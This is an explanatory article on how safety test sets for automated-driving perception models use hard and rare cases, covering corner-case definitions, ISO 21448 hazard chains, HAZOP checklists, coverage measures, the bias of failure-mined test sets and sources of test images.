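# Hard and rare cases in safety test sets for perception models: what they measure and what they leave unknown

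## Why are hard and rare cases added to a safety test set?

A perception model is a trained computer model that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a description of the surroundings. In an automated car, this is typically a list of nearby road users with their types, positions and speeds, which the planning software uses when it brakes or steers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors of existence (the model misses a pedestrian or reports one who is not there), errors of classification (it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist) and errors of state (it underestimates a car's speed).

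Developers don't write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect recordings, have people label the objects in them, and train the model until its output matches the labels. Engineers cannot work out how the finished model will behave by inspecting its internals, so a safety argument depends largely on tests with other labelled recordings that were kept out of training. A test compares the model's output with the labels and gives a score, such as the share of pedestrians found. A common score for detectors is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. Every object in the test set usually counts equally.

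The result therefore depends heavily on what is in the test set. In a representative test set, conditions appear about as often as they do in use. An enriched test set is designed to overrepresent difficult or unusual inputs.

### What an average hides

Suppose two pedestrian detectors, A and B, are tested on images of the same 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in heavy fog. The fog images form a slice, which is a part of a test set whose images share a stated condition.

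| Slice | Pedestrians | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,800 | 9,506 (97%) | 9,604 (98%) |
| Heavy fog | 200 | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,626 (96.3%) | 9,644 (96.4%) |

B has the better overall score but misses four out of five people in fog. Fog makes up only 2 per cent of the set, so A's overall score would drop by just 1.2 percentage points if it found nobody in fog.

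If a rare condition appears once in 10,000 images, a representative test set of that size contains about one example, which gives almost no information about the failure rate. Collecting 200 examples by chance would mean recording and labelling about two million images. A team that searches for the condition, or stages it, needs only the 200.

Real detectors can also score well overall while doing poorly on rare objects. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo trained a vehicle detector on the company's public driving data (*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, 2022). Its average precision was 0.895 over all vehicles and 0.900 over regular ones, between three and seven metres in size, but only 0.602 on vehicles larger than seven metres. The overall figure is close to the one for regular vehicles because they made up 96.18 per cent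 of the total. A second version, trained mostly on labels produced by another model, did as well on common vehicles but reached only about 0.44 on large ones.

According to the survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), widely used public benchmarks such as KITTI and nuScenes contain too few cases of debris, erratic pedestrians or extreme weather, so a model can do well on them and still fail where safety is at stake. An industry engineer interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) described edge cases as "drowned in the signal of the average". Another interviewee, who manages a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, said that the impact in the most severe crashes destroys the recording hardware, so those crashes never enter the data, and recording more ordinary driving would not add them.

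Giving every test case equal weight is a poor fit for safety. In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, observe that developers can account for severity by over-sampling the cases that matter. An enriched set therefore gives some cases more weight than others, and someone has to choose those weights. An equally weighted average can also make a model look less safe than it is. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, imagine a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is almost certainly harmless, but the usual metrics count it the same as missing someone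 directly in front of the car.

### Hard is not the same as rare

A hard case is an input on which models of a given kind tend to perform worse, and a rare case is one that comes from a condition that seldom occurs in use. A case can be hard but common, rare but easy, both hard and rare, or neither.

| | Common in use | Rare in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Models usually cope** | A car ahead in daylight | A car in an outlandish colour scheme, near and fully visible |
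| **Models tend to do worse** | A pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van | A pedestrian in a Halloween costume |

Abrecht and colleagues write that "not every rare case is difficult", even among cases that did not appear during development. People tend to forget this, so a test set full of rare cases may be easier than it looks.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare from hard objects slightly differently, by why the model fails. An object is rare when the training data contain too few like it, and hard when the scene is ambiguous, for instance because something blocks most of the view. More training data can fix failures on rare objects but not on hard ones. To check that the two can be separated in practice, the researchers trained five copies of a detector from different random starting points, had them score the same vehicles, and selected the vehicles on which the copies disagreed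 most. Large vehicles, their stand-in for rare ones, made up 13.72 per cent of this selection, compared with 2.60 per cent of a random sample. When they removed the physically hard objects, those that were far away or had returned few laser points, the share of large vehicles rose to 24.61 per cent. In a separate comparison, they added vehicles that an earlier model had got wrong to the training data, which favoured hard examples and did not improve the detector.

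Whether a case is rare or hard affects how to respond to a poor score. A poor score on flatbed trailers, which are rare, is a reason to collect more training examples of them, while a poor score on hidden pedestrians, who are hard to detect, may be a reason to add a sensor or drive more slowly.

Much of the literature uses "corner case" for inputs that are rare, hard or both, and uses it loosely. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that one published scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the conditionally automated cars then on sale from BMW and Daimler drove themselves only in traffic jams. They propose a definition that refers to the training data alone. A new input $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if and only if

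$$P_{D}(x, y) \approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the data seen in training. The definition covers unfamiliar objects in an otherwise familiar scene (an aeroplane on the road, for a model trained on city streets) and familiar objects under a change that affects the whole image, such as fog or darkness. It also implies that a condition stops being a corner case once developers train on it.

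That definition makes the term precise, but it leaves out how often a condition occurs in use and how difficult it is. Fog still hides pedestrians after a model has trained on a thousand fog images, and testers would still want to include it in a safety test.

### Describing inputs by meaning and by pixels

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD might include only motorways, by day, without snow and below a certain speed. Engineers describe the ODD in words and plan test data in the same terms, such as the number of images taken at night or in rain. The model, however, receives only numbers. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The input space, which is everything the model could receive,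 can therefore be described by meaning or by raw data, but no simple rule translates between the two descriptions.

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two distributions, one over properties of the world, such as weather and traffic, and one over what a particular sensor delivers. Using a different camera changes the second but not the first. An input can also be ordinary under one description and strange under the other. In an example they cite, someone pastes a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network detects a person. A list of weather conditions and road types would not lead a tester to that failure.

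An enriched test set contains only a few hundred of the enormous range of possible images that count as "heavy fog". The model's actual weak spots may also fall into categories that people have no word for. Willers and colleagues conclude that it is hardly possible to predict which situations will be rare and critical for the network.

### From a triggering condition to a hazard

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, a standard on malfunctions, in which a part departs from its specified behaviour. But a detector can mistake a road sign for a car while running exactly as built. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), to address dangers of this kind. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents an analysis method based on ISO 21448, notes that ISO 26262 covers the shortcomings of AI components poorly, while SOTIF covers them explicitly.

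ISO 21448 describes such harm as the result of a chain of events. The chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. This insufficiency is a weakness already present in the system, either a gap in its specification or a technical limit. In a single component such as the perception model, the result is a wrong output, which can contribute, alone or together with others, to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if the surroundings allow it and nobody regains control in time. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes.

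A perception error does not always lead to a dangerous event, so a model's error count is not a count of dangerous events. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that misreads a new kind of stop sign, absent from its training data, as another sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops despite the error.

On this account, fog is a condition that exposes the defect, not the defect itself, and an enriched test set is a collection of such conditions, real or suspected. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a test scenario in these terms, as a triggering condition combined with an operational situation. The test provides no information about how often a vehicle will meet the condition on the road.

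Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard defines "triggering condition" in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines the latter, so any attempt to explain hazardous behaviour by its causes is circular. They start from harm instead, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. In their worked example, plates of ice lie on the roof of a truck, where the sensors of the car behind can barely observe them, and the car keeps its usual distance. The hazardous behaviour is an omission, so a tester who looked only for sudden wrong manoeuvres would miss it.

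ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether anyone knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work concentrates on areas 2 and 3, which the standard treats differently. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers must explicitly evaluate the risk from the known scenarios in area 2, while for the unknown scenarios in area 3 they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The paper also warns that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team can move a hundred scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by discovering them and still miss the most dangerous one.

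### Three jobs for test data

Testers can use test data to estimate how well a model performs in normal use, to probe weaknesses that someone already suspects, or to find weaknesses nobody has thought of. Estimating performance requires a sample that reflects normal use. To probe a suspected weakness, testers need many examples of one chosen condition, and how often that condition occurs in normal use hardly matters. Finding unsuspected weaknesses requires data that testers did not choose based on their own suspicions.

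Willers and colleagues at the supplier Bosch base their account of testing on the difference between foreseeable and unforeseeable problems. They recommend targeted tests for known or predictable critical cases, aided by checklists of known hazards. They think unknown problems can be found only by chance, so they recommend collecting field data at random across the operational design domain (ODD). They also say that field testing needs to be combined with other methods because brute force cannot cover an open world.

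This division is part of a list of nine "safety concerns", which are underlying issues with deep neural networks that can cause a functional insufficiency or make safety hard to judge. In a 2024 paper, Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original list, revised it to fourteen concerns.

| Concern in 2020 | What became of it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Data approximate the real world badly | Split into four: limits to specifying the ODD, gaps in covering it, biases in the data, mismatch between development data and data in use |
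| The world changes over time | Kept |
| Nobody can explain the network's decisions | Kept |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Kept |
| Unreliable confidence values | Extended to the wider problem of quantifying uncertainty |
| Brittleness: small changes of input, large changes of output | Kept |
| Test data too close to training data | Kept, under the name of leakage |
| Dependence on the quality of labels | Kept |
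| Metrics that ignore safety | Extended to performance evaluation as a whole |
| (none) | New: side effects of choices made in building the model |
| (none) | New: gaps between what developers intend, specify and build |

According to the 2020 account, targeted tests help with poor data, rare critical situations and brittleness. Random field data help mainly with rare situations, because they can reveal ones that nobody had listed. In the revision, Abrecht and colleagues make a stronger case for purpose-built data. They say a strong safety argument may require several test sets and slices that need not match how often situations occur in the operational design domain (ODD). These include robustness sets, which show how a network behaves in novel situations.

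Enriched sets thus probe known weaknesses, and the dispute is over how far they help with the other two jobs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how easily claims based on these sets can broaden. In its worked example, which follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, developers generate hazardous scenes with a simulator or a generative model and add them to the test subset. They then present the results as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements under extreme conditions. This is sound if it means that the system coped with the generated scenes, but a claim about extreme conditions in general would also cover scenes that nobody generated.

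Willers and colleagues warned against mixing rare scenarios into the data used to estimate general performance. Discovery is difficult in principle. Abrecht and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every rare case, especially at the pixel level, yet ISO 21448 requires developers to determine how much those cases contribute to the remaining risk.

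## How are the hard and rare conditions chosen?

Teams can choose which conditions, such as fog, to include in an enriched test set by analysing how the sensor and the scene might go wrong, filling in a taxonomy of corner cases, working through combinations of conditions, or collecting inputs on which an existing model has failed. A project can use all four methods. They leave different gaps, and collecting past failures also introduces a bias that can make the worse of two models look better.

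### Hazard analysis with guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a plant into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then use a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "no", to ask what would happen if a parameter departed from its intended value. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in general, without a particular algorithm in mind. They chose it over two other standard kinds of risk analysis because it works for systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

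1. Model the vision process. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, whose output an algorithm then processes. Information about the scene can get lost anywhere along the way, and a hazard is whatever causes such a loss. The model has seven "locations": light sources, the medium, single objects, objects in relation to one another, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
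2. List the parameters of each location. There are 52 in all. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.
3. Apply 17 guide words to every parameter. Seven are standard in any HAZOP. The researchers added ten for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" for effects that repeat regularly across the scene.
4. Interpret the resulting 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three of the authors worked through each location, wrote down what each combination could mean and what damage it could do, and then compared results.

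The work took a year. Some combinations had no meaning that anyone could find and others had several, so the list came to 947 entries. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, reports that the published list has 1,470.

A generic entry has to be made specific to a task before anyone can look for it in images. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) adapts the entries to stereo vision, which estimates distance by finding the same point in the pictures from two cameras. Zendel reprints the full list, so readers can trace fog from guide word to test image.

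| Stage | Entry 183 |
|---|---|
| Location | Medium |
| Parameter | Transparency |
| Guide word | Less |
| Meaning | The medium is optically thicker than expected |
| Consequence | Less light can pass through |
| Hazard | Low contrast could lead the algorithm to match the wrong points |
| What the test image must show | Fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance |
| Image accepted | Frame 31 of the sequence "mountain_1" in the Sintel dataset |

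The only image of fog that the analysts accepted from any of the datasets they examined is a frame from Sintel, an animated short film, although several of those datasets consist of road scenes. Someone who saw only a tick beside "fog" would probably not expect the image to be animated.

The 2017 study started from about 750 generic entries. The researchers discarded those irrelevant to stereo vision, discussed the remaining 350, and merged duplicates until they had 117 specialised entries. They then searched five families of public stereo datasets (Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, Freiburg and HCI) for at least one image per entry. At least two people examined each dataset. An image counted only if the hazard took up enough of it (for example, 1/64 of the area) and the dataset had reliable distance values there.

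The datasets searched had usable images of 48 of the 117 hazards and no images of another 50. For the other 19, the candidate images lacked distance values, showed the hazard too small, or divided the experts. The missing hazards include a rainbow, a cloud of pollen or small leaves in front of the whole scene, and dried mud on one of the two lenses, all of which a car camera could easily encounter. The paper lists 32 missing cases for future dataset builders. Half of them are "negative" tests, which check whether the algorithm marks its output as invalid when no correct answer is expected.

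Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the images they had picked were difficult. They ran nine stereo algorithms (the abstract's count; the paper lists eight) and sorted every image into one of five bins by its share of badly wrong pixels. For every algorithm and every dataset, hazard images were over-represented in the worst bins and under-represented in the best. Some clustering was bound to appear, because the analysts were told to prefer the image that showed each hazard most strongly. The result shows that people with a checklist can pick out difficult images, but it is much weaker evidence about any single checklist entry, since most entries have only one or two images. The researchers want more than one data point per hazard, ideally a series of increasing severity that shows where an algorithm starts to fail.

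The percentage of relevant hazards that a test set covers means little without the hazard list and the rules for accepting an image. The 2015 study applied the generic list to stereo vision. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, and the annotators found 76 of those, or 26 per cent, in KITTI, a set of road scenes. Two years later, the list was shorter and the rules were stricter. KITTI then covered 14 of 117 entries, or 12 per cent, even though the later study also included a newer edition of the dataset.

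Hazard analysis has the major advantage of finding conditions that no dataset contains. A checklist entry with no matching image can serve as an informal specification for a new image, and Zendel's group later used the checklist this way to assemble WildDash, a dataset of road scenes. The method doesn't show how often a hazard occurs in use. Some failures are also hard to find with it because it starts from loss of information. For example, a model might miss a pedestrian in a Halloween costume in good light and at close range, even though no information is lost on the way to the camera.

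### Taxonomies, and a definition meant to replace them

In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues published the best-known scheme for organising difficult inputs in automated driving research. *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, Moers and colleagues, 2023) summarises its five levels, which run from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
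|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values, in a few pixels or across the image | Dead pixels, overexposure |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Different weather, a different location |
| Object | A thing absent from the training data | A bear, a wheelchair |
| Scene | Familiar objects in unusual numbers or places | A demonstration, a tree lying on the street |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person suddenly crossing the road |

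Heidecker and colleagues extended this in 2021 to radar and lidar. They separated hardware faults, such as a broken mirror in a lidar, from physical effects, such as black objects, which lidar detects poorly. They also added a "method layer" for cases caused by the design or deployment of the neural network.

A taxonomy is useful for noticing that a test set has plenty of bad weather and no strange objects, but analysts still have to come up with the specific objects, such as a bear, themselves. HAZOP, by contrast, makes them consider "less transparency" even if they hadn't thought of fog.

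Schmidt and colleagues object to the whole approach. There is no end to the examples, so working through them one at a time doesn't scale. The examples reflect what humans find difficult, and they ignore what the model has seen in training. Their alternative is the definition given earlier, which asks only whether an input has a density near zero in the training data. They call an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene a semantic corner case, and a change to the whole image a covariate one. The covariate type has the condition

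$$P_{D,X}(x) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{D,Y}(y) > 0,$$

where $P_{D,X}$ is the distribution of the training images and $P_{D,Y}$ that of their labels. With these two types the researchers can redescribe most of the older levels, apart from scenarios that depend on events over time.

Researchers can't measure the density of an image directly, so they estimate it. They pass each training image through the first part of a segmentation network (a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or person) and average the internal activations into a single vector. They then fit a statistical model to these vectors. A new image counts as a corner case if its vector falls in a region with few training vectors. For networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather, this method separated real images of fog, rain, snow and night almost perfectly from the training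 data.

The table below shows the results for artificial fog. Separation is the chance, in per cent, that the method rates a random foggy image as stranger than a random clear one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The segmentation scores for two networks, P2F and U3HS, measure the average overlap between predicted and labelled regions.

| Fog density | Separation | Score of P2F | Score of U3HS |
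|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Light fog is difficult to tell from clear weather and lowers performance only a little, while thick fog is easy to tell apart and lowers it more. Schmidt and colleagues take this as support for the definition, because an image that barely differs from the training data shouldn't count as a corner case. That seems fair, but the very high correlations they report between detection and loss of performance are weak evidence because they come from only three fog levels.

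The distribution-based definition solves the scaling problem, but there is a good case for keeping the lists. One reason is that a condition can stop meeting the definition and still be dangerous, as noted for fog. Another example is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, which the researchers treat more as a matter for cautious driving than for perception.

Another reason to use a list is that people can read it. An assessor who sees the entry "fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance" can object that the fog in the test images is too thin, or ask why there is none at night. Assessors can't raise similar objections about the density of an activation vector. When a model fails on an image chosen for a list entry, the entry also gives them a possible cause. Zendel and colleagues name this as the advantage of hazard images over randomly picked ones.

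A density estimate also needs an image to work on, so it can't reveal that a condition is missing. Tülleners and colleagues listed seven corner cases, turned them into search criteria, and searched nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The search for people in wheelchairs returned nothing, a useful result that the team could get only because someone had put "wheelchair" on the list. For a team with millions of unlabelled recordings, however, a density estimate would be a sensible way to decide which ones people should look at first.

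### Covering combinations of conditions

Conditions occur together, and a detector that works in fog by day and on clear nights may fail in fog at night. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten conditions with three values each already give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. The standard compromise in software testing is pairwise coverage, which requires only that every pair of values from different conditions occur together at least once. The ten conditions have 405 such pairs, and a single image covers 45 of them.

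A smaller case shows how it works. Take weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night) and road (motorway, country road, city street). There are 27 full combinations and also 27 pairs: nine of weather with light, nine of weather with road and nine of light with road. Each image covers three pairs, so nine images could be enough, and they are:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Motorway | Country road | City street |
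| **Rain** | Country road | City street | Motorway |
| **Fog** | City street | Motorway | Country road |

Every row and every column contains each road type once, so the test set covers every pair of conditions. It leaves out 18 of the 27 possible combinations of three conditions, including fog at night on a motorway. If a model fails only when three particular conditions coincide, the test set has a one-in-three chance of including that combination.

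The general measure goes by the name of $k$-projection coverage:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{combinations of } k \text{ values that occur in the test set}}{\text{combinations of } k \text{ values that are possible}}.$$

Pairwise coverage is $C_2$. A larger $k$ catches more complicated interactions and needs far more data.

A coverage figure depends on which values go into its denominator. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) trained a network to find railway tracks in RailSem19, a set of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. With the labels they had chosen, the data covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog didn't lower the coverage figure. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the network's segmentation score fell from 57.68 to 43.87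 per cent.

The same thing happens in the nine-image example. Adding snow to the weather values raises the number of pairs to 33, of which the nine images still cover 27. Coverage drops from 100 to 82 per cent, although the test set has not changed. A high score shows that a team has been thorough in covering the conditions it listed. To find conditions missing from the list, the team needs something like a hazard analysis.

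Sahu and Carlan point out two smaller defects in the measure. It counts a pair as covered after a single image, which is not enough to estimate how often a model fails under those conditions. It can also include implausible combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to remove those that hardly ever occur or that nobody could record.

### Collecting the failures of existing models

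A team can run a model on a large pool of labelled data and keep the examples it gets wrong, instead of predicting which will be difficult. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs for testing image classifiers, from pictures that a standard network had misclassified. ImageNet-D uses pictures made by an image generator, selected because several models got them wrong.

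Search-based testing generates failures in simulation. A program changes the settings of a scene, such as the height of the sun or the position of a pedestrian, and checks whether the model's output got worse. If it did, the program changes the settings further in the same direction.

Defect-based testing, which Sahu and Carlan adapt from conventional software, starts with human judgement. A software tester names a class of defects, such as division by zero, and writes inputs likely to trigger it. For a trained model, Sahu and Carlan propose that engineers pick a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage or sensitivity to noise, and state which kind of defect it addresses. The engineers add data where the existing data fall short on that measure, then check whether the additions lower the model's performance, which would reveal a weakness. They can then repeat the process with another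 measure. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser as well as on the railway network.

These methods can find weaknesses that have no name and that no expert would have listed. They can't find failures under conditions absent from the pool or the simulator, and a team that mines recordings needs correct labels to know that a failure has occurred. Zendel and colleagues warn about taking only the hardest images of a dataset. Doing so saves the work of inspecting every image, but the selection reflects the quirks of the metric that defined "hardest" and any repetition in the data. For example, twenty near-identical frames from one dark tunnel may fill the top of the list.

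Failure mining also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 images, with 600 failures in common. On a test set made up only of A's failures, A would score 0% and B 40%, even though the two are equally accurate on the full 10,000. Using only B's failures would reverse the scores.

| Test set | Images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
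| Images on which A failed | 1,000 | 0% | 40% |
| Images on which B failed | 1,000 | 40% | 0% |
| Images on which either failed | 1,400 | 29% | 29% |

If a test set consists only of images that model A fails on, A scores zero by construction. Model B's error rate on the set is $P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})$, which measures how closely B's mistakes resemble A's and need not reflect how many mistakes B makes overall. The set can even rank a worse model above A. Suppose A fails on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and model C fails on 1,500, including 700 of those A fails on. C is worse overall, but it scores 30 per cent on the test set.

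The same thing happens when a team compares a model with a newer version of it. Some failures are due to chance, as the disagreements among Jiang and colleagues' five detectors showed. If engineers retrain A without improving it, the new version might fail on 800 of the 1,000 images that A failed on, and on 200 others. Its score on the mined set would then rise from 0 to 20 per cent, which the team may well report as progress.

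Pooling the failures of both models, as in the last row of the table, makes the comparison between A and B fairer, but not comparisons with C. ImageNet-D's use of several models has a similar, partial benefit. A better remedy is to use the failures to decide which conditions to test. If many of A's mistakes involve wet tram tracks, testers can collect a new batch of images of wet tram tracks without using any model to select them. That batch is fair to every model, and it shows how often A fails in that condition, which the mined images can't show.

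Defect-based testing runs the same risk if engineers discard new data that the model handles well, because this selection itself lowers the measured performance. The fog result on railway tracks doesn't have this problem, because the researchers added fog to every test image and kept them all.

### Do people and networks find the same things hard?

Hazard lists and taxonomies depend on people being able to predict what will cause a model to make errors. The best evidence that they can comes from the 2015 study, in which Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazards in three stereo datasets and ran six algorithms on the images. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was higher inside the outlines than over the whole images, by factors between 1.05 and 2.23. In control boxes of the same size placed at random, the error rate was about the same as for whole images.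 The KITTI results were erratic, partly because the laser scanner that supplies the correct distances also fails on reflections and dark surfaces.

People designed those six algorithms by hand, without neural networks, and experts knew how they worked. Many entries on the stereo list would not trouble a human observer, such as a row of identical, evenly spaced lamps along an epipolar line. This is the single line in the right picture that a stereo algorithm searches to match a point in the left one, so it can easily mix up the lamps. The experts could predict this difficulty from the search procedure. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a trained pedestrian detector arrives at its output. The 2017 study included at least one method with a trained network, but most of the others were again designed by hand.

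The evidence is much weaker for a neural network in road traffic. Tülleners and colleagues took the objects in nuScenes that matched their seven corner cases and found that a detector called CenterFusion missed 57 per cent of them on average. But CenterFusion was a weak detector, with an overall score of 0.449 when the best lidar-based systems reached 0.73 to 0.77. The researchers would have expected it to miss about 50 per cent anyway, so on these figures expert knowledge added about seven percentage points.

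The comparison is too rough to settle much either way. The 50 per cent is an expectation, and the paper gives no miss rate for the objects that matched none of the corner cases. A detection whose centre was more than 50 centimetres off counted as a miss. The search was also very broad. nuScenes mentions rain only in free-text descriptions of whole scenes, so every object in a rainy scene became a corner case, and the seven corner-case descriptions matched about 32,000 of 122,778 labelled objects. One of the seven concerned reflections that rain causes in lidar data, but CenterFusion uses only a camera and radar. A more precise list of corner cases might have done better.

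The railway experiment hints at how much difficulty for a network can differ from difficulty for a person. Fog lowered the network's score by about 14 percentage points, while random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it by about 53, to roughly 5 per cent. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 1, noise of that strength makes a photograph look grainy, but a person would still see the tracks easily. Most people would presumably have ranked the fog as harder. This is an inference, because Sahu and Carlan did not test human observers, but it fits the earlier example of the guitar pasted over a monkey, which fools a network but not people.

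A good score means little if the test set is full of conditions that only people find hard. Experts also miss the conditions that only the network finds hard. It is therefore safer to treat each condition an expert lists as a hypothesis about a particular model, and to check it by comparing the model's error rate under that condition with its error rate on ordinary inputs from the same source. A condition that proves no harder than ordinary inputs may still be worth keeping, because the next version of the model could fail on it.

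## Where do the test images come from, and are they a fair test?

A team that wants to test a model on fog or wheelchairs needs labelled images of them. It can search existing recordings, collect dashcam clips and other public video, stage scenes, alter ordinary images, use a simulator, or create images with a generative model. Real images of rare conditions are scarce and expensive. Artificial images are cheap, but they may be harder or easier for a model than the real condition. Any test can also mislead if the labels are wrong or if the model was trained on the test images.

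### How scarce the real images are

The best figures on how scarce rare cases are come from *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026). Annotators looked at all 423,798 images, drawn from eleven public driving datasets, and marked everything that belonged to one of 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and snow. This took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, must have taken over 7,000 hours of labour. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than about one in 1,400, and some appeared in fewer than 50.

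Software could in principle do the searching. Embacher and colleagues had various models rank images by how well they matched a phrase such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches". The best model without extra training scored 14.27 per cent, where 100 per cent means that every relevant image is ranked at the top. Typical mistakes were returning medical vehicles in a search for medical staff and dirty windscreens in a search for fog. The relevant images that such a search does find are presumably easy to recognise, so a test set made of the top results would probably be too easy.

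Recording new cases is also slow. The dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) took two years to collect and contains 1,000 scenarios of nine seconds each, or two and a half hours of driving. Real crashes are even rarer. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents 48,144 labelled frames from roadside sensors on a German motorway, with only ten crashes among them. Fog is not especially rare, yet Foggy Driving, a test set of real images, has only 101 of them, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

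### Six sources compared

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving data | High, mostly for searching | Real scenes, known sensors | None | By hand, often with lidar to help |
| Dashcam and public video | Cheap to obtain, slow to sort | Real scenes, unknown cameras | None | By hand, from the video alone |
| Staged scenes | High per scene | Real sensors, artificial event | Good, within what is safe | Good, since the team knows what it placed |
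| Altered images | Very low | Depends on the effect | Good for the strength of the effect | Copied from the original image |
| Simulation | High at first, then low | Limited by the models of scene and sensor | Almost complete | Exact, but perhaps by other conventions |
| Generative models | Low, plus checking | Often convincing to the eye | Moderate | Usually new ones, by hand |

*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, Bosch and the University of Kassel) gives the usual reasons for using artificial data: collecting real data takes time, depends on luck, and can be dangerous. Staging a scene with real objects removes the reliance on luck but not all of the danger. A team can put a crate on a closed road, but to stage a child running out between parked cars, it would use a dummy, which moves differently from a child.

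Four recent test sets illustrate these trade-offs. CODA (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes from recorded driving. The researchers wanted objects that block the car's path, or are about to, and that either belong to an unusual class or are unusual examples of a common one. They took most of the 1,500 scenes from ONCE, a Chinese collection of a million scenes, which they filtered in four steps.

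1. Group the lidar points above ground level into objects, and mark each object in the camera image.
2. Discard objects that a segmentation network assigns to the background, such as buildings and trees.
3. Discard objects that an existing detector recognises as common road users.
4. Have people inspect the scenes that are left, about 10 per cent of the total.

The filtering left 1,057 scenes, about one in a thousand, and CODA adds 443 from KITTI and nuScenes. The third step saves a lot of work, but it makes CODA partly a collection of one detector's failures, with the bias described in the previous section. Standard detectors reached an average recall of at most 12.8 per cent on CODA, and the filtering lowers that figure. Only 4 per cent of the scenes are rainy and 9 per cent are at night, so CODA mainly tests strange objects in good conditions.

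*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes DashBench, a set of 1,709 clips in 88 categories taken from dashcam and social-media video. Dashcam collections consist mostly of accidents. For example, MM-AU, one of the team's two sources, has 9,142 clips with a collision and 626 without. To balance this, the researchers searched 13,200 social-media videos for other hazards and found 314 usable clips. Five annotators spent four months selecting and labelling the clips.

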